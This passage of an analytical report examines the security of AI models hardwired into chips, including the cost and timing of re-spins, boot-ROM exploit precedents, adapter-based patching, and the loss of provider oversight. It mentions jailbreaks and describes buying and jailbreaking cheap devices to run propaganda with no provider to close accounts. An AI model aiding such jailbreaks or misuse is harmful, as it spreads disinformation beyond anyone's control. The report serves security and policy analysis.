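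| Load a corrective adapter | Yes | If the design accepts adapters | If the design accepts adapters and the owner installs it |
| Withdraw the model | Yes, and the GPUs can run another | Yes, but the chips have no other use | No |
| Replace the chips | Unnecessary | Re-spin, then swap the cards | Re-spin, then a recall |

### How long does a re-spin take?

Sources differ on what Taalas's two-month figure for a re-spin includes. Bajic counts from the day Taalas receives a model to the finished hardware, and The Next Platform reports the same period for working cards. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) gives two months as the tape-out time alone. If so, manufacturing would still have to follow, and because a foundry usually takes three months or more, the total would be at least five months.

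Taalas launched the HC1 19 months after Llama 3.1 8B came out, and Willison presumes from the model's age that the lead time is quite long. But Taalas was developing the whole chip during that period, so changing only two metal layers should be much quicker. There is no public record yet of the company putting a second model on a chip in two months.

Users would be exposed for longer than the re-spin takes. Someone has to discover and report the flaw, and the maker has to retrain the model and repeat the safety tests and backdoor searches before tape-out. After production, someone has to replace the old chips.

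### What would it cost?

*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* estimates that the first version of the HNLPU would cost $184 million and each later change of weights $44.3 million. The later chips would cost less because they reuse most of the masks. New masks account for $36.9 million of the $44.3 million, and wafers, testing and packaging make up the rest.

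These estimates suggest how many repairs an operator could afford. Over three years, the team puts the cost of one HNLPU without updates at $186.2 million, and that of a cluster of 10,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs with similar output at $530.4 million. After *n* re-spins, the HNLPU is still cheaper if, in millions of dollars,

$$186.2+44.3\,n<530.4$$

This allows seven re-spins in three years, or about one every five months. The real number is probably much lower, because the comparison is based on each H100 producing only 45 tokens per second, and a GPU that serves many users at once can produce far more. Even seven re-spins would be too few to make new chips for each new jailbreak.

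Taalas expects its own changes to be relatively cheap. Kharya told The Next Platform that getting a customised chip in reasonable volumes costs one-hundredth as much as training a model. On that basis, the chips for a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $10 million.

Li's estimates for a chip with seven billion weights imply that a recall would cost $19 million for 100,000 replacement chips ($190 each) and $167 million for a million. These figures leave out shipping and labour, and the chip would probably be bigger and more expensive than the paper suggests. Some owners would also never send their devices back.

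At these prices, a maker would probably hold repairs until the next planned version. Li recommends hardwiring only models that need an update every one or two years, and compares them to long-term support versions of Linux. But device makers choose those versions largely because volunteers and companies keep supplying security fixes for them, and a hardwired model can't receive such fixes.

### The boot-ROM precedent

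Phone makers have already dealt with flaws in read-only memory. A phone's boot ROM holds the small program that begins the secure-boot check described earlier. Each piece of software then checks the next one, so the security of the whole phone depends on a program its maker can't correct.

On September 27, 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on the boot ROM of every iPhone from the 4S to the X. It let anyone holding the phone run their own code as it started up. Apple had been shipping the flaw since the 4S went on sale in 2011, and MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) put the number of affected devices in the hundreds of millions. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion knew of no practical fix when they wrote the advisory for the CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that handles reports of security flaws. They concluded that only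 replacing the device would guarantee protection.

On the day checkm8 appeared, Apple's newest phones already had a corrected boot ROM, but Apple was still selling the iPhone 8, which had the flaw. According to Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019), Apple was unlikely to pay for new masks to fix older models, since it hadn't released a corrected iPhone 4 after a similar attack in 2010. AppleInsider's *Apple's Mac T2 chip has an unfixable vulnerability* reported that the flaw also affected the T2, a security chip in Mac computers. Apple kept selling Macs with a T2 until June 2023.

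Trail of Bits advised journalists, activists and politicians to buy an iPhone with an A12 chip or newer, which would avoid a permanent flaw in earlier chips. In June 2026, the security firm Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, an attack on the boot ROM of the A12 and A13. People who had followed the advice and bought a phone with either chip therefore had a different permanent flaw, undiscovered at the time. The A14 and later chips appear to be safe from this attack, but the flaw in the A12 and A13 can't be fixed, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*. Sims, in *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years*, adds that Apple planned to support the iPhone 11, which has an A13, with new software for at least another year, so a phone can have every available update and still be vulnerable.

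Usbliter8 exploits a fault in how the USB controller handles undersized data packets, which lets an attacker overwrite the boot program's working memory without altering the ROM. A hardwired model also relies on working memory and an interface to the host, so a similar fault could let an attacker change its behaviour without changing its weights.

Qualcomm has had the same problem as Apple. In May 2026, it confirmed a boot-ROM flaw that the security company Kaspersky had found in several Qualcomm chips. Punto Informatico's *Vulnerabilità BootROM nei chip Qualcomm* reports that Qualcomm can't patch the chips already sold and will fix the flaw only in future ones. The affected chips include a modem for industrial equipment and processors in many low-end phones. Industrial equipment often stays in use for many years, and makers of hardwired models may want to put them in similar products.

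The attacks on Apple and Qualcomm chips require physical access, and restarting the phone undoes the changes made with checkm8. A jailbreak or prompt injection against a language model needs only text, which can come from anywhere. Flaws in language models are also much more common. Nine years passed between the public iPhone boot-ROM attacks of 2010 and 2019, and nearly seven more before usbliter8, while people find new jailbreaks all the time. But a boot-ROM attack can give someone control of the device, whereas a jailbreak often produces only an answer the model should have refused.

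### Patching around a ROM

Chip designers can make a ROM partly repairable by adding a small writable memory and a few registers that hold ROM addresses. When the processor reads one of those addresses, it gets the contents of the writable memory instead. Makers of PC processors have long used this method to correct microcode.

In a hardwired model, a similar circuit could leave a faulty weight in place and add a correction to the result. If the ROM holds 5 and the weight should be 2, the circuit subtracts 3*x* from 5*x*. For a whole matrix, this gives

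$$y=Wx+\Delta x$$

where Δ is zero everywhere except at the corrected weights. To identify one weight among eight billion, the patch memory needs a 33-bit address, plus about six bits for the correction. A megabyte would therefore hold corrections for about 200,000 weights, or 0.003% of the model. That could help with manufacturing defects, but retraining usually changes most of the weights.

An adapter makes better use of the memory. A megabyte can hold a million 8-bit numbers, enough for rank-16 adapters on seven matrices of 4,096 by 4,096. Each adapter can shift every weight in its matrix. Li's hybrid design allows larger changes by keeping the query, key and value matrices in SRAM, and Li expects it to retain 70–80% of the energy savings.

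If the maker can repair part of the model, an intruder may be able to change that part too. Koppe and colleagues, who read the microcode ROM of an AMD processor, also wrote microcode, including Trojans, and loaded it into older AMD processors through the update mechanism. Keeping the weights fixed protects them but leaves some flaws that the maker can't repair. To repair those flaws, the maker needs writable memory, which it then has to protect.

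### Are the chips like open-weight models?

The blog post *AI baked into silicon* compares hardwired chips with open-weight models. In both cases, nobody oversees or logs use, and the maker can't revoke access or force an update. But the post argues that a chip is harder to modify and can't be copied like a file, so anyone who wants to misuse a hardwired model needs an actual chip.

The limit on copying matters most for an unpublished model, because the number of chips limits how much people can use it. This limit lasts only until someone extracts the weights and shares them as a file. The limit matters very little for the HC1, whose model is already public. A chip that accepts adapters may not be much harder to modify than an open model.

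A hardwired chip is worse than an open model for an owner who wants security updates. The developer of an open model can publish corrected weights for users to install for free, but a chip owner may have to buy a new device. *AI baked into silicon* predicts that manufacturers will see this as an advantage, because it gives customers a reason to upgrade every year.

According to the blog post, disinformation is a greater concern than the most dangerous kinds of misuse. The cheapest chips will probably spread most widely, but they will probably be too limited to give meaningful help to someone trying to make a pathogen. However, someone could buy a few thousand cheap devices, jailbreak them and use them together as a portable data centre for propaganda, with no provider to close the accounts. The blog post therefore recommends thorough safety tests before a model goes into millions of chips,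 though it describes current tests as far from comprehensive.

Some buyers would see the lack of outside control as a benefit. Medical conversations could stay on the device. *AI baked into silicon* also describes a hypothetical country that buys a million chips with a model suited to its language and culture, so that it can run public services without depending on a foreign supplier. Without remote access, the supplier couldn't shut the chips down in a dispute, but it also couldn't repair them.

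### Keeping the chips in a data centre

Much of the loss of control comes from selling the chips to the public rather than from fixing the weights. A hardwired chip can run in a data centre behind the same accounts, logs and filters as a GPU. The HC1 already runs behind an online service, and AMD (2026) plans to combine the technology with its Instinct GPUs.

Those GPUs could also help with repairs. A filter could detect the types of request that the hardwired model handles badly and send them to a corrected copy of the model on the GPUs, leaving the rest to the faster chips. AMD hasn't announced such a feature. Moving all the traffic to GPUs would be harder. Taalas claimed in February that the HC1 was 73 times as fast as NVIDIA's H200, according to SiliconANGLE, so the operator would need spare GPUs and users would probably wait longer for answers.

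Withdrawing a hardwired model is also more expensive than withdrawing one that runs on GPUs. An operator can load another model onto GPUs the same day, but a finished Taalas chip runs only the model it was made for, so withdrawing that model leaves the operator with useless cards. This gives the operator a financial reason to keep a flawed model in service and rely on filters.

The maker and the operator may also be different companies. If a hospital bought hardwired cards for its own servers, it could log their use, filter their answers and switch them off, but the maker could not.
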